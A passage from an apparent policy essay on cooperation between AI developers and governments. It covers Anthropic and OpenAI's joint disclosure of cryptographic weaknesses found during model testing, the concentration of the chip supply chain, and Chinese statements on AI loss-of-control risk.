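Cooperation between leading developers had a small test in December 2026. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They aren't publishing their methods or saying exactly when they found the weaknesses, and they are adding safeguards so that their models don't help people develop new attacks.

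The companies agreed to keep findings secret, but they did not agree to stop looking for them. They say testing models before release gives defenders time, and they plan to move their own systems to newer cryptography by mid-2027.

The MIT cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI companies (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because adversaries would carry on. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the facts support her. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months of each other, and everyone else learns from the announcement that there is something to find.

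Secrecy may still be worthwhile if it lasts long enough. The middle of 2027 is nearly seven months after the announcement, about the same as the followers' measured lag. The actual delay could be longer, because the models that made the discoveries are ahead of anything the companies have released. It could also be shorter if a weaker model, or a human mathematician with a good hint, is enough. Banks and hospitals with old systems will probably take longer to switch than Anthropic and OpenAI.

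This was an easy case for cooperation because the two parties were under one government, both depended on the cryptography in question, and neither would have earned much by publishing. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, still calls the joint statement rare. An agreement to give up billions of dollars in sales would be much harder to keep.

### Reasons for hope

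Developers and governments share some interests, even between the United States and China. Criminals with strong hacking tools threaten hospitals in both countries, and neither government wants terrorists to get help making a virus. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies called for collective action on cyber defence, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). An agreement limited to misuse would restrict its members less than a general pause, and most of them would want to comply for their own protection.

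The supply of advanced chips is also far more concentrated than the supply of models. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the best AI chips, three companies make nearly all of the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the chips' finest details. A handful of suppliers could build inspection features into most new chips, though not into those already sold. This advantage will shrink as Huawei and China's chip factories improve.

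Chinese officials have expressed concern about losing control of AI. In 2024, a framework from China's cybersecurity standards committee listed loss of control among the technology's risks. In January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum that nobody can accelerate with confidence without working brakes. These statements required no sacrifice, and Chinese companies kept publishing powerful models. Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights is better evidence, because the company gave up something, if only briefly.

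An agreement may also need fewer parties than there are developers. The US and Chinese governments could each bind their own companies by law, so they could agree to limits that dozens of competing companies never would. They would still have to verify compliance, and the shorter the followers' lag, the less time they would have to negotiate before the capabilities they wanted to limit had spread.
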